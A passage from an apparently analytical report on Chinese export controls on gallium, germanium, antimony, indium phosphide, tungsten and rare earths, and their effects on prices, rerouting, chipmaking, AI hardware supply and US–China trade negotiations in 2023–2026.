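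**Supply and price.** The calculation begins with the exports that China withholds and subtracts whatever stocks can replace. The price outside China then rises until two responses close the remaining gap: other producers make more, and buyers use less. The model describes this with

*n* = (*P′*/*P*)^ε_S − (*P′*/*P*)^ε_D,

where *n* is the lost supply as a share of what buyers outside China used before, *P′*/*P* is the new price divided by the old one, and ε_S and ε_D are the price elasticities of supply and demand. For gallium these are 0.40 and −0.53, and for germanium 0.69 and −0.245. The published elasticities and prices imply roughly the following balance for every 100 units that buyers outside China used before the cut-off:

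| | Gallium | Germanium |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese supply lost, after use of stocks | −86 | −23 |
| Extra output from other producers | +46 | +17 |
| Left for buyers | 60.5 | 94.5 |
| New price (old price = 1) | 2.58 | 1.26 |

The figure of 46 extra units of gallium is the most doubtful in the table. It depends on idle plants in countries such as Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan, and USGS was not sure those plants could restart quickly. In its pessimistic case, spare capacity runs out once China withholds just over 41 per cent of its exports, after which prices and losses climb much faster.

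To estimate industrial output, the model assumes that American gallium supply falls in the same proportion as supply in the rest of the world outside China. It then uses a table of what 405 American industries buy from one another to find the pattern of production closest to the old one that uses no more gallium than is available. The closest pattern is the one with the smallest sum of squared changes in purchases between industries, sales to final users and value added.

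The model limits the direct damage to products that contain gallium. If those products make up 10 per cent of an industry's output, the model assumes that the industry uses no gallium once its output has fallen by 10 per cent. Any further fall comes from lost orders or missing parts elsewhere in the economy.

The loss to GDP is the sum of the losses in each industry's value added, which falls with output and then a little more because the remaining gallium costs more. Makers of semiconductor devices account for 46.5 per cent of the loss from gallium. The rest is spread across many industries, with circuit-board assemblers, car-electronics firms and computer makers among the larger losers. The photographic and photocopying equipment industry loses the most relative to its size.

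Losing both metals costs $3.4 billion, with a range of $1.7 billion to $9.0 billion. This is slightly less than the sum of the separate losses, because some firms would cut production if they lost either metal, and the sum counts those cuts twice.

The $3.1 billion estimate covers the raw metal, compounds and wafers that American industry uses, but not finished devices from abroad. If a laser factory in Asia ran out of gallium and stopped supplying American data centres, the damage would not appear in the estimate. Since so much AI hardware comes from foreign factories, the model probably understates what a worldwide cut-off would cost American data-centre builders.

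### Prices after the ban

Prices in Europe rose much more than the model's estimate. Wachtmeister compares the peak price after the controls with the price before them. The right-hand column below shows the change in the annual average between 2022 and 2025, which is less affected by short spikes.

| | USGS model, one year without Chinese exports | Wachtmeister, peak European price | Annual average, 2022 to 2025 |
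|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium | +158% | +365% | +34% |
| Germanium | +26% | +400% | +217% |
| Antimony | not modelled | +437% | about +300% |

The annual averages come from USGS's yearly summaries. The gallium figure is the average value of American imports, and the germanium and antimony figures are market prices.

Part of the gap between forecast and outcome comes from the choice of measure. Wachtmeister's peaks include the effect of the licences as well as the ban, and they record prices in a thin market where a few anxious buyers can move the price. The model estimates what buyers would pay once the market had settled. For gallium, the forecast was too low compared with the European peak, which was more than twice the modelled increase, but too high compared with the average US import price, which rose by only about a third, from $432 a kilogram to $580. Import values mix different purities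 and include long-term contracts, whose prices usually respond slowly to a sudden rise.

The model also removed a supply of Chinese gallium that foreign factories in fact kept. Exports of unwrought gallium, the raw metal, were near zero to all countries through much of 2025. But exports of wrought gallium, a separate customs category for metal that has been worked further, averaged only 4 per cent lower after the controls than before.

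Germanium fits the forecast less well, because its average price rose about eight times as much as the model predicted. One reason is that the disruption lasted longer than the model assumes. The model covers a disruption of up to a year, in which stocks replace much of the lost germanium, but a company can use its stocks only once. Tolcin reports that China exported 36.7 tonnes of germanium metal in the first nine months of 2023, 18.8 tonnes in the same months of 2024 and 7.5 tonnes in 2025.

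Producers elsewhere also did not respond as the model assumed. A Tennessee operation that produced zinc concentrate containing germanium suspended work in November 2023 and had not restarted by the end of 2025. The model also held demand fixed, but buyers who fear a ban try to stockpile.

China's export controls do not explain the whole increase in European germanium prices. Much of it came in the second half of 2024, when prices inside China were also rising, so something was tightening the Chinese market too. From the middle of 2025, Chinese prices slipped while European prices kept rising, which is better evidence of the controls' effect.

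Antimony peaked earlier, at $27.50 a pound in June 2025, according to Klochko's monthly prices. By November it had dropped to $20.30, still about twice its August 2024 level.

### Rerouting through third countries

High prices abroad gave traders a reason to find ways around the ban. American law did not prohibit anyone from buying the metals, so the only legal barrier was Chinese law. The best-documented case is antimony, which Reuters investigated in *How U.S. buyers of critical minerals bypass China’s export ban* (2025), published by BNN Bloomberg.

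Between December 2024 and April 2025 the United States imported 3,834 tonnes of antimony oxides from Thailand and Mexico, more than in almost all of the previous three years combined. Neither country mines much antimony. Each has one smelter, and Mexico's reopened only in April. Both countries had meanwhile become top-three destinations for Chinese antimony.

Reuters found in shipping records that Thai Unipet, a subsidiary of the Chinese producer Youngsun Chemicals, sent at least 3,366 tonnes of antimony products to the United States between December and May, about 27 times as much as a year earlier. The buyer was a Texas company that had previously obtained most of its antimony oxide from Youngsun itself. The records do not show where the raw material came from, so they cannot prove that any one cargo broke the rule. But legitimate production in Thailand could hardly have grown so fast.

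Klochko estimates that American imports of antimony oxide rose from 24,000 to 39,000 tonnes in 2025. If imports were spread evenly over the year, the Thai and Mexican cargoes made up at most about a quarter of imports in the months that Reuters examined. The rest must have come by other routes or from other producers, such as Belgium and Bolivia, which had supplied the United States before.

Production figures show where gallium comes from better than shipping records do. Schnebele estimates that American imports rose from 11 to 25 tonnes in 2025. Japan and Russia, the only primary producers outside China that year, made about 9 tonnes between them. At least 16 tonnes of these imports therefore came from recycled scrap, old stocks or metal that Chinese refiners had originally produced. Kumar and Kotasthane describe the United States as having diversified successfully towards Canadian, Japanese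 and German suppliers. The companies selling to the United States did change, but they still depended largely on gallium from China.

Some Chinese gallium reached the United States under false labels. Levi Parker, head of the American trading firm Gallant Metals, told Reuters that his company obtained about 200 kilograms a month. He said buying agents in China collected the metal from producers, and a shipper sent it through another Asian country in packages labelled as iron, zinc or art supplies. At that rate, one small trader would import 2.4 tonnes a year, about an eighth of American consumption. Parker wanted 500 kilograms a month but feared that larger packages would attract attention.

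MOFCOM began a campaign against smuggling and transshipment in May 2025. Chinese exporters risked fines, loss of their right to export and, in serious cases, more than five years in prison. A lawyer at White & Case told Reuters that prosecutors could also act against a seller who had not tried hard enough to identify the final user.

The campaign had a quick effect. Malaya's *Chinese exports of 2 critical minerals plunge even as rare earths rebound* (2025) reports that antimony exports fell 88 per cent from January to June, and germanium exports fell 95 per cent. Antimony shipments to Thailand fell 90 per cent from their April record, and those to Mexico stopped.

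The fall in exports also hit countries that the ban did not target. Wachtmeister finds that Belgium, home of the refiner Umicore, received no germanium from China after May. Small quantities of the metal are easy to hide and any foreign customer could resell it, so MOFCOM could tighten the American ban only by reducing exports to other countries too. This made the policy more damaging to China, because it gave European and Asian governments their own reasons to look for other suppliers.

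### Whether American production stopped

American gallium consumption was about 19 tonnes in 2025, slightly more than in 2024. Under the USGS model, it would have fallen from 19.7 tonnes in 2022 to about 12. Users did not sustain production by drawing down their stocks, which hardly changed. The consumption figures therefore show no sign of the lost output that makes up nearly all of the model's GDP loss.

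American factories had to change what they bought. Imports of gallium arsenide wafers fell from 152 tonnes in 2024 to 110 tonnes in 2025, while imports of gallium metal rose. Kumar and Kotasthane attribute the steady consumption to these larger metal imports and to more wafer production in the United States.

The evidence for germanium is thinner. American imports of the metal dropped by two-thirds in 2025, to 7 tonnes, which Tolcin attributes to the ban. Imports of germanium dioxide rose from 11 to 17 tonnes, probably because buyers wanted Canadian material before possible tariffs. Combined imports fell from about 32 tonnes to 24. USGS has published no estimate of total American germanium consumption since 2021, so there is no direct way to tell whether users ran short.

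Kumar and Kotasthane think American firms probably did not run short of germanium, since they had bought heavily in 2023 and 2024 and recycle a good deal of scrap. They also suppose the government released metal from its stockpile, but Tolcin has no data on such releases. Fibre makers can start from germanium dioxide, which remained available, whereas makers of infrared lenses need the metal. Any shortage would therefore have affected lens makers and their military customers more than data centres.

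None of these figures shows that an American chip plant or data-centre project stopped because it lacked the three metals. National totals would not reveal a short stoppage at one factory, or a defence contractor waiting months for a particular crystal, so they cannot rule out local damage. But they make a large loss of chip output very unlikely, at least from a shortage of gallium.

Kumar and Kotasthane conclude that the controls raised American costs but failed to give China lasting leverage, partly because a country under a ban can still buy through other countries. The gallium figures support this conclusion for the ban that MOFCOM imposed. They are weaker evidence about what would have happened if MOFCOM had refused licences for every destination, as it could still threaten to do. The Canadian, Japanese and German suppliers would then also have run short of Chinese metal, and American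 buyers would have had to compete with them for what was left.

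## Early 2025: Licences for indium, tungsten and seven rare earths

The mineral controls of 2023 and 2024 mostly followed American restrictions on chips. In 2025 the second Trump administration raised tariffs on Chinese goods, and MOFCOM responded to those with mineral controls too. On 4 February, the day the United States imposed an extra 10 per cent tariff on almost all Chinese goods, MOFCOM announced export licence requirements for certain products of tungsten, indium, molybdenum, bismuth and tellurium. On 4 April, two days after the United States announced a further 34 per cent tariff, MOFCOM added seven rare earths: samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium.

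Neither announcement named the United States or banned exports to anyone. Xinhua (2025) quoted a ministry spokesperson who called the February licences a common international practice. CGTN's *China announces export control measures on certain rare earth-related items* (2025) gives national security and non-proliferation as the official reasons for the April licences. The dates suggest retaliation, and both Wachtmeister and the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission treat the two measures as responses to tariffs. China was now using materials for chips and lasers as leverage in a general trade dispute.

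Both rules took effect on the day MOFCOM published them, so foreign buyers had only what was already in their warehouses.

### What needed a licence

The February list was narrower than the names of the five metals suggest. SMM's *Export Controls Imposed on Tungsten, Tellurium, Bismuth, Molybdenum, and Indium-Related Items* (2025), a translation by a Chinese metals-information company, lists three indium products (indium phosphide, trimethylindium and triethylindium) but not indium metal. The only molybdenum product is a fine powder for missile parts, so the molybdenum that chipmakers buy fell outside the rule. The tungsten entries cover the oxide, some carbides, certain heavy alloys, large solid pieces, and ammonium paratungstate, a salt from which refiners make the oxide and then the metal. MOFCOM did list bismuth and tellurium metal. Exporters also needed permission to send abroad the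 technology for making any of these goods, including process settings.

The April list went further down the supply chain. It covers sputtering targets as well as metals, alloys, oxides and compounds of the seven elements, according to *China Imposes Export Controls on Certain Medium-to-Heavy Rare-Earth-Related Items*, a translation by the compliance consultancy CIRS Group. A sputtering target is a piece of very pure material that a machine bombards with ions, knocking off atoms that settle as a thin film on a wafer or another surface.

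The list also includes samarium-cobalt magnets, and neodymium-iron-boron magnets that contain dysprosium or terbium. Neodymium-iron-boron magnets are the strongest common type, and MOFCOM set no minimum content for the two added elements. Neodymium itself stayed off the list, so neodymium-iron-boron magnets without dysprosium or terbium needed no licence. Exporters still had to declare whether their goods were controlled, and customs officers could hold a shipment while they questioned the declaration. Even uncontrolled magnets could therefore be delayed at the port until someone showed what they contained.

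MOFCOM also tried to influence how foreign manufacturers used the material. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, cites South Korean press reports that the Chinese government sent letters to Korean makers of transformers, batteries, displays and other goods soon after the April rule. The government reportedly told them not to sell equipment containing Chinese heavy rare earths to the US military or its contractors. China's industry ministry had also drafted rules in February for tracing rare earths through the supply chain. The rules took effect on 28 July, and the Commission expects them to make the export licences easier to enforce.

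### Materials in every laser and chip

How quickly a cut-off hurts depends on whether a factory uses up the material with each product or needs it only for its machines. Laser factories use up indium phosphide with each laser they build on it. These lasers emit light at the wavelengths that glass fibre absorbs least, so they suit longer links than gallium arsenide lasers do. A data centre needs them in many of its transceivers, the modules at each end of a fibre that turn electrical signals into light and back.

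Wallstreetcn's *磷化铟，再发预警*, a Chinese article on the shortage, describes how manufacturers make indium phosphide wafers. They heat very pure indium and phosphorus under high pressure until the two combine, then remelt the compound and slowly pull a single crystal from it. Phosphorus escapes easily from the melt, so they seal the surface with liquid boron oxide and control the pressure closely. They slice the crystal into wafers (also called substrates) and polish them. Laser makers then grow thin layers of related compounds on top, often using trimethylindium as the source of indium. MOFCOM had put both the wafers and trimethylindium under licence.

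Demand for indium phosphide rises with link speed. A typical module carrying 800 gigabits per second has four optical lanes, and one carrying 1.6 terabits has eight, according to Wallstreetcn. If every lane has its own laser and detector, the faster module needs about twice as much indium phosphide. Designers can reduce this by splitting one laser's light among several lanes and encoding the data with silicon components. For short distances they can also use copper cable or gallium arsenide lasers, but long, fast links still need indium phosphide.

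Bismuth and tellurium have a minor role in the same modules, where small coolers made with bismuth telluride keep some lasers at a steady temperature.

Tungsten goes into the chips themselves. Copper carries current through most of a logic chip's wiring, but copper atoms can spread into silicon and ruin a transistor, so chipmakers often use tungsten for the short vertical contacts that join the transistors to the first layers of wiring. In flash memory, which keeps data when the power is off, tungsten also forms the control lines between the stacked layers. Chipmakers usually deposit the tungsten by passing tungsten hexafluoride gas over the wafer, where it reacts and leaves the metal behind.

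The February announcement covered materials used to make the tungsten in this gas, but not the gas itself. A foreign gas producer with tungsten in stock could keep operating for a while, and chip plants held their own stocks of gas. A refused licence for oxide would therefore affect a chip plant only after a delay, and through several companies. Once the gas ran out, the plant could not finish its wafers. The length of this supply chain also makes the effect on chips hard to trace, because a higher gas price could result from Chinese licensing, more expensive ore or growing demand for memory.

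Molybdenum can replace tungsten in some uses. It conducts better in very thin lines, and some memory makers have begun to use it instead. MOFCOM controlled molybdenum only as missile-grade powder, so a company that switched would also have faced fewer Chinese restrictions on the metal it used. But switching requires changes to machines and recipes, so an existing production line could not do it quickly.

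### Materials built into machines

Dysprosium and terbium are mainly additives. Neodymium magnets weaken as they heat up, and a small amount of either element helps them keep their magnetism. Geopolitechs reports that lithography machines and ion implanters, which shoot charged atoms into silicon, contain such magnets. In a lithography machine, magnetic motors position the wafer with extreme precision. Samarium-cobalt magnets resist heat better and would be the natural substitute, but MOFCOM put them under licence the same day.

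A magnet can last as long as the machine it is in. If a plant has 500 machines and one in fifty needs a new magnetic motor each year, a year without spares would disable ten of them. Running out of tungsten gas would stop the whole plant. A magnet shortage would do more harm to companies that make chipmaking tools, because every new tool needs magnets. The shortage would slow the construction of new chip plants long before it reduced output at existing ones.

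Hard drives also contain neodymium magnets, which swing the arm that reads and writes the data. Data centres keep much of their bulk data on these drives. The magnets go into the product itself, so a drive factory that lost its supply would run out of them about as quickly as a chip plant would run out of tungsten. But drives run fairly cool, so their magnets need little dysprosium or terbium.

The yttrium in etching machines slowly wears away. These machines carve patterns into a wafer with plasma, a hot gas of charged particles that often contains fluorine. The plasma also erodes the chamber walls, and particles that come loose can spoil the chips. Toolmakers therefore line chambers with yttrium oxide or yttrium fluoride, which resist fluorine well. When the lining wears thin, the plant has to replace or recoat the part.

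The coatings use little yttrium. A layer of yttrium oxide 0.2 millimetres thick weighs about a kilogram per square metre. Spraying wastes some of the powder, but a coating company could still keep enough in one storeroom to last a long time. If yttrium supplies stopped, chip plants would be affected as their stocks of spare parts ran down, which could take months.

### Waiting for indium phosphide

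The clearest evidence of harm to AI hardware comes from AXT, a Californian company that makes most of its indium phosphide wafers in China. *China's control over indium phosphide exports threatens AI data centre rollout*, a Reuters investigation (Chen and Mo, 2026), ranks AXT as the world's second-largest producer. AXT and Sumitomo Electric of Japan together make almost 80 per cent of the world's supply, and JX Advanced Metals, also Japanese, makes about 10 per cent.

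AXT received its first export permits in late June 2025, according to Semiconductor Today's *AXT returns to profit, driven by record quarterly revenue from InP* (2026). Until then, AXT, one of the two main suppliers, had been unable to ship the newly controlled wafers out of China for almost five months. It faced this delay even though, as it told investors that summer, it did not believe any of its indium phosphide went into military products.

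The company's quarterly results show the effect of the permits and of the demand that built up behind them.

| Quarter | AXT's indium phosphide sales ($m) | AXT's total revenue ($m) |
|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | 3.6 | 18.0 |
| July–September 2025 | 13.1 | 28.0 |
| October–December 2025 | not given | 23.0 |
| January–March 2026 | 13.6 | 26.9 |
| April–June 2026 | 30.7 | 47.6 |
| July–September 2026 | 54.3 | 73.4 |

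Supply remained uncertain after the first permits. AXT missed its revenue forecast of $27 million to $30 million for the last quarter of 2025. Semiconductor Today's *AXT’s Q4/2025 revenue constrained by delay in China export permits* (2026) attributes the miss mainly to MOFCOM issuing fewer indium phosphide permits than the company expected. Around that time, a permit took about 60 business days, or twelve weeks, according to the investment site TipRanks. Laser makers could not plan production around a supplier that did not know which orders it could ship.

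In May 2026 AXT still called the permits "the most significant challenge we currently face". Permit delays had disrupted its Taiwanese customers VPEC and LandMark Optoelectronics, which make optical components. By Chen and Mo's figures, the average price of a six-inch wafer had risen 250 per cent since the controls began, from about $1,430 to $5,000.

Laser makers can absorb the higher price more easily than the delay. If, for illustration, one wafer yields 10,000 working lasers, the wafer's share of each laser's cost rises from 14 cents to 50 cents. A module with eight lasers then costs less than $3 more to make. A laser maker that can't get the wafer loses the whole sale, as a converter maker does without gallium, and has fewer substitute materials than the converter maker.

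Coherent, an American laser company that buys from AXT, warned investors about the shortage in early May. Nvidia had announced a $2 billion investment in Coherent in March and another in its rival Lumentum. A week after the warning, Coherent's chief executive, Jim Anderson, travelled to China with President Trump's business delegation, partly to raise the licence delays. US officials told Reuters that American and Chinese negotiators had also discussed the delays in Seoul before the two presidents met.

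*China's InP export relief falls short, suppliers race to secure 2027 supply* (Han, 2026) reports that MOFCOM began approving a new batch of exports in late May 2026, though people in the industry called the relief limited. The order of events is consistent with a Chinese concession, but the discussions were private and MOFCOM did not answer Reuters' questions. The American government used some of its time with Chinese leaders to ask for a semiconductor material, which shows China's leverage even without a record of what, if anything, the United States gave in return.

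### Licences or demand

Chinese licensing explains only part of the shortage. By August 2026, suppliers said that China had eased some of its controls on wafers. Yet *Long-term contracts tie up InP capacity due to data center optics demand* (Liu, 2026) describes a severe shortage as data centres upgraded to faster links. Sumitomo told Reuters that the controls had not affected its production, but it uses much of its output itself and could not make up other laser companies' shortfall.

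James (2026) reports in *Lumentum CEO warns of impending bottleneck on critical material* that the company's chief executive put supply at about 30 per cent below what customers wanted. The gap reflected a shortage of laser factories as well as material. Lumentum had quadrupled its output and was still sold out through 2028, so even unlimited Chinese permits would not have satisfied its customers that year.

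AXT's figures show its main constraint shifting from permits to production capacity. In the spring of 2025 the company lacked permits. In August 2026 it told investors that it had enough stock to exceed its sales forecast if more permits arrived. By November its order book had grown to more than $500 million, including multi-year contracts, and it was rationing supply to all its customers. Semiconductor Today's *AXT’s revenue grows 162% year-on-year to record $73.4m in Q3* quotes a manager who said demand was growing faster than AXT could add capacity. Part of the rise in sales came from higher prices, but AXT had also more than doubled its capacity during 2026.

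Licensing did the most damage while it stopped shipments altogether, and later it worsened a worldwide shortage. Withholding a tenth of the supply does little harm when factories elsewhere have spare wafers, but by 2026 none did. Growing demand for AI thus gave China more leverage from the same licence rule.

### Wafers that stay in China

AXT needs no licence to sell to customers in China. China accounted for more than half of its revenue in the second quarter of 2026, as sales to Chinese laser makers more than doubled for the second quarter in a row. Semiconductor Today's *AXT’s revenue grows 17% in Q1 after greater-than-expected export permits* (2026) reports that North America's share was 1 per cent in early 2026, down from 6 per cent a year earlier, and attributes the fall to permit restrictions. The North American figure probably overstates the loss somewhat, since US laser companies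 also have factories in Europe and Japan.

The wafers that stayed in China could still reach American data centres inside finished products. Chinese companies make two thirds of the world's optical transceivers, according to *FCC optics ban would hit US hyperscalers, Counterpoint says* (Stanciuc, 2026). The February rule covers only the material, so a Chinese firm can build a laser from an unlicensed wafer and export the laser in a module. As the consultant Paul Triolo told Reuters, China can slow exports of the material without blocking the finished product. American laser makers then lose orders, while American data centres may just change suppliers.

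American policy could add to the effect of China's licensing rule. In August 2026 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telecoms, was drafting a ban on Chinese transceivers. If it bans them while China is still slow to grant licences, American buyers will need more transceivers from the companies that have trouble getting wafers.

Counting production by company nationality can understate China's position. *China has plenty of indium but not enough InP wafers* (Wang, 2026) attributes to China more than 70 per cent of the world's primary indium but only about 10 per cent of finished indium phosphide wafers. The wafer figure probably counts AXT as American, but AXT's plants are in China, and MOFCOM's power depends on where the plant is. A count by location would give China a far larger share of wafers.

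China has reasons not to cut exports too far. Its own laser makers are short of wafers, and Zhou (2026) calls the country "both chokeholder and a sufferer" in *The Material Crunch*. Chinese producers are expanding quickly. Yunnan Germanium's shipments grew 74 per cent in 2025, and in April 2026 it announced that it would spend $28 million to raise its capacity to 450,000 wafers a year. These companies also need export licences, and a source at one of them told Reuters there was no evidence that the government favoured them over AXT. Slow exports still left more wafers for laser makers in China, whether or not MOFCOM intended it.

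Some foreign buyers have looked for wafers elsewhere. LandMark signed a long-term contract with Sumitomo, and American firms tried to make their own. New plants usually take two or three years, so this helps little before 2028. Other buyers have tied themselves more closely to AXT. Lumentum agreed to buy its wafers until the end of 2031 and paid $43.5 million in advance. In the model by Clayton and colleagues, threatened buyers look for substitutes, but when wafers are this scarce, a company may reasonably prefer a supplier under Chinese control to a long wait for a Japanese one.

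Comparing indium phosphide with germanium shows how much discretion MOFCOM has. AXT also makes germanium wafers in China, under the 2023 licensing rule. Its sales of them fell from $2.9 million in the second quarter of 2024 to $0.3 million two years later. Demand may explain some of the fall, but the company told investors in 2025 that germanium permits were hard to get. Its sales of indium phosphide, which also needs a licence, rose more than eightfold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026.

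### Yttrium, magnets and the chip plants

Customs data show that yttrium became scarce abroad after April 2025. Wachtmeister finds that Chinese exports of yttrium oxide resumed in July, at about half their earlier level. Most went to Japan and South Korea, and none had gone to the United States, the Netherlands or Germany by October.

This could have been serious for chipmaking, since two of the largest makers of etching machines, Applied Materials and Lam Research, are American. But they can buy coated parts as well as oxide. Many of the companies that coat chamber parts are in Japan and South Korea, so the shipments that resumed went where the chip industry could use them. They also left foreign producers dependent on countries that China could cut off later, as American gallium buyers were in 2025. Wachtmeister's average covers only the first few months after the rule, which is too short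 a period to tell a permanent cut from a slow start.

Dysprosium oxide was also scarce. Exports fell by 29 per cent on average, almost all the later shipments went to South Korea, and the European price rose by as much as 289 per cent. But toolmakers mostly buy finished magnets rather than oxide, and total magnet exports recovered by that summer. Carmakers had to stop some production lines before then.

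There is no comparable public record of a chip plant closing for lack of yttrium, magnets or tungsten. This is some evidence that chip plants were less exposed than car factories, which reported trouble within weeks of the April rule. Chip plants cost billions, their customers watch deliveries closely, and a listed company could hardly hide a long closure, so some sign of equal exposure should have appeared by the end of 2025.

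Smaller problems are harder to rule out. Toolmakers and chipmakers seldom publish their stocks of yttrium and spare magnets, so outsiders cannot tell whether a plant had two years' supply or was weeks from running short. A plant that delayed maintenance or paid ten times the usual price for a coated part would have little reason to announce it, and a toolmaker that delivered late could blame any of several hundred suppliers.

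The small volumes needed are probably the main reason there were no stoppages. A few kilograms of yttrium can coat a chamber, so a modest stock lasts a long time and one approved shipment can supply many machines. The parts also wear slowly, which gave companies time to wait for licences. Carmakers benefit less from either advantage because they need new magnets for every vehicle and try to keep few parts in stock.

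Substitutes for yttrium are of limited help. A chip plant could return to aluminium oxide linings, which toolmakers used widely before yttrium, but they wear faster in fluorine plasma and can shed more particles. Engineers would have to test the change on each process before using it on expensive wafers. Recycling helps even less with yttrium in the short run, because stripping and recoating a worn part saves the part but uses fresh yttrium. Companies can recover magnets from old hard drives, but only where there is a plant to process them.

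Laser makers had few substitutes for indium phosphide and small stocks of it, but they kept producing because MOFCOM granted some licences, Japanese plants kept running and Chinese factories could use wafers without a licence. The controls caused higher prices, missed deliveries and lost sales, but the output of optical links still grew. The growth in those two years is poor evidence that the industry could have withstood a refusal of all licences in 2026, when the market had no spare wafers.

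## May to July 2025: Shortages and the first exchange of minerals for chip technology

Under the April rule, a magnet containing dysprosium or terbium could leave China only with a licence. MOFCOM's export control bureau in Beijing, which handled the applications, had 30 staff when the rule took effect, according to Reuters reporting carried by 2LT. By early June it had 60, but only three senior officials could approve a licence. Factories in the United States, Europe and Japan had by then stopped for lack of magnets. In July the United States lifted restrictions on chip technology in return for faster approvals.

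### How a queue stopped factories

MOFCOM aimed to process each application within 45 working days, or about nine weeks. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that applications touching on national security could take longer, with no stated limit. The ministry reviewed each case, then sent it to other ministries, which could ask for more information. According to the Asia Society, applicants often did not know why officials had escalated a case or whom to contact about it.

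Even if MOFCOM refused no applications, the delay could close a plant. If a car factory had four weeks' worth of magnets, its supplier applied on the day the rule began, and approval took nine weeks, the factory would stand idle for five. Cars use these magnets in the small motors that move wipers and seats, and a carmaker can't sell a car without them.

The queue also held up magnets that needed no licence. All rare-earth permanent magnets share one customs code, as SMM's *Rare earth permanent magnets' exports in May 2025 hit a new historical* (2025) explains, so customs officers could not tell from the code which ones contained dysprosium or terbium. Reuters' sources, cited by GDN Online, said customs delayed even low-performance magnets for household appliances.

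Chinese customs data show how far shipments fell. The January to March averages and the April total in the table are calculated from the half-year total and monthly changes reported by SMM and in *China's exports of rare earth magnets to the US surge in June* (Lv and Howe, 2025).

| 2025 | Magnet exports to all countries (tonnes) | To the United States (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| January–March, monthly average | about 5,090 | about 620 |
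| April | about 2,630 | 246 |
| May | 1,238 | 46 |
| June | 3,188 | 353 |
| July | not given | 619 |

American buyers received 645 tonnes from April to June, about what they normally receive in one month. Licensing must explain most of the shortage. American tariffs, which reached 145 per cent in April, could explain some of it, but exports to the rest of the world, which did not face those tariffs, were also 73 per cent lower in May than in the first quarter.

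Ford stopped its Chicago plant, which makes the Explorer, for a week in May. It had already planned a week of downtime and brought it forward, according to Argus Media's *Ford pauses production at Chicago plant*, so it lost less output than the headlines suggested. A month later its chief executive, Jim Farley, still described supply as "hand-to-mouth". He said in an interview that MOFCOM was approving Ford's applications one at a time, as reported by Naughton and Miller (2025) in *Ford CEO says rare earth supply is ‘day to day’ after plant*. In Japan, Suzuki suspended production of its Swift and expected only a partial restart on 13 June, according to AutoTechInsight's *Suzuki halts production of Swift models*.

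European parts makers closed several plants and production lines. Their trade association, CLEPA, reported on 4 June that companies had filed hundreds of applications since early April and that China appeared to have approved about a quarter. According to CLEPA's *Urgent action needed as China's export restrictions on rare earths disrupt European* (2025), officials rejected some applications on procedural grounds and demanded commercially sensitive information for others.

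It is hard to tell how much of the delay was deliberate. Some American industry figures called the backlog a "strategic excuse", since China could have hired more reviewers. Cory Combs of Trivium China, a policy research group, told Reuters it was unclear whether the cause was inertia or intent. A nine-week review that began in the first working days after the rule would have ended in the second week of June, or later allowing for public holidays. An overworked office keeping to its own timetable could therefore have caused much the same shortage in May as a government applying pressure.

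### A tariff pause that did not mention rare earths

The shortage had only begun to reach factories when American and Chinese negotiators met in Geneva. On 12 May they announced that, for 90 days, the United States would cut its new tariffs on Chinese goods from 145 to 30 per cent and China would cut its own from 125 to 10 per cent. According to the White House's *Joint Statement on U.S.-China Economic and Trade Meeting in Geneva* (2025), China also agreed to "suspend or remove the non-tariff countermeasures taken against the United States" since 2 April.

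The two governments soon disagreed about whether that promise covered magnets. The joint statement does not mention rare earths, and the April licensing rule applied to every country, so China could argue that the rule was not a measure "against the United States". On 14 May MOFCOM suspended its April sanctions on named American companies, according to the law firm White & Case. The licensing rule stayed in place.

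American officials thought they had obtained more than this. Resumed rare-earth exports had been a key American demand in Geneva, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Seed Daily, and a US official told Reuters that China was moving slowly on promises to issue licences. If Chinese negotiators made such promises, they did so outside the published text. In that case, the dispute is more about how quickly a ministry must process applications to keep an unwritten part of the agreement than about whether China broke the agreement.

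The United States responded with its own export restrictions. On 23 May BIS sent Siemens a letter requiring licences for sales of chip-design software to China, and Synopsys received one on 29 May. The same requirement applied to Cadence, the third large supplier. Together the three had more than 70 per cent of the Chinese market, according to MLex's *US lifts China export curbs on Synopsys, Siemens, Cadence software* (2025). A long cut-off would have hurt China's chip designers, including those not designing chips for AI.

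The US government also suspended some sales of jet-engine technology, chemicals and machinery to China. The New York Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that this was a response to China's mineral restrictions (excerpted in AIAA, *U.S. Suspends Exports of Jet Engine and Semiconductor Technology to China*, 2025). In early June the administration also announced a plan to refuse exports of ethane, a gas that Chinese plastics makers buy in large quantities (Blum, *As China restricts rare earths, Trump targets ethane in plastics manufacturing blow*, 2025).

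On 30 May President Trump wrote that China had "totally violated" the Geneva agreement, and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, accused it of "slow rolling" its compliance. China's embassy replied that the United States was abusing its semiconductor controls (Ma 2025, *U.S. trade rep says China still restricts rare earths*). On 2 June MOFCOM said the United States had broken the agreement by issuing new guidance on AI chips, stopping design-software sales and planning to revoke Chinese students' visas (Bodeen 2025, *China slams U.S. for ‘exacerbating the uncertainty’ by limiting chip design software*).

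### The exchange agreed in London

Trump and Xi spoke by phone on 5 June. Trump had asked for the call after American companies complained about looming magnet shortages, according to Invezz's *Rare earths, tariffs & trust* (2025). The next day Reuters reported that suppliers to three American carmakers had received six-month licences. On 7 June MOFCOM offered qualified applicants a faster "green channel", apparently aimed at European buyers, according to Trivium China's *China’s commerce ministry shows signs of loosening rare earth export controls* (2025).

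Negotiators then met in London on 9 and 10 June and agreed on a framework. Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, told reporters that the United States had taken a number of measures "when those rare earths were not coming" and that people should expect them to be lifted, BusinessWorld reported. According to Newsday, he said the American restrictions would ease "when they [the Chinese] approve the licenses".

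The United States said the two sides signed the London agreement on 24 June, but CSIS's *London Calling* notes that they did not release the full text. Lutnick repeated that the United States would lift its measures only once rare earths were flowing, according to Fortune (2025). On 27 June a MOFCOM spokesperson confirmed the arrangement, saying in a statement quoted by S&P Global (2025) that China would approve eligible applications and the United States would cancel restrictive measures "accordingly". Caixin Global (2025) reports that a White House official described an additional understanding to speed up rare-earth shipments.

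BIS withdrew the software restrictions by letter. Synopsys received its letter on 2 July, with immediate effect (Synopsys, 2025), and by 3 July all three suppliers had announced that they could sell to China again. The restrictions had lasted less than six weeks. When asked about design software, ethane and aircraft engines on 4 July, MOFCOM described its licence reviews and the lifting of American restrictions as parts of the same process. Xinhua's *China's commerce ministry says dialogue, cooperation are right way* (2025) quotes a spokesperson calling the framework "hard-won".

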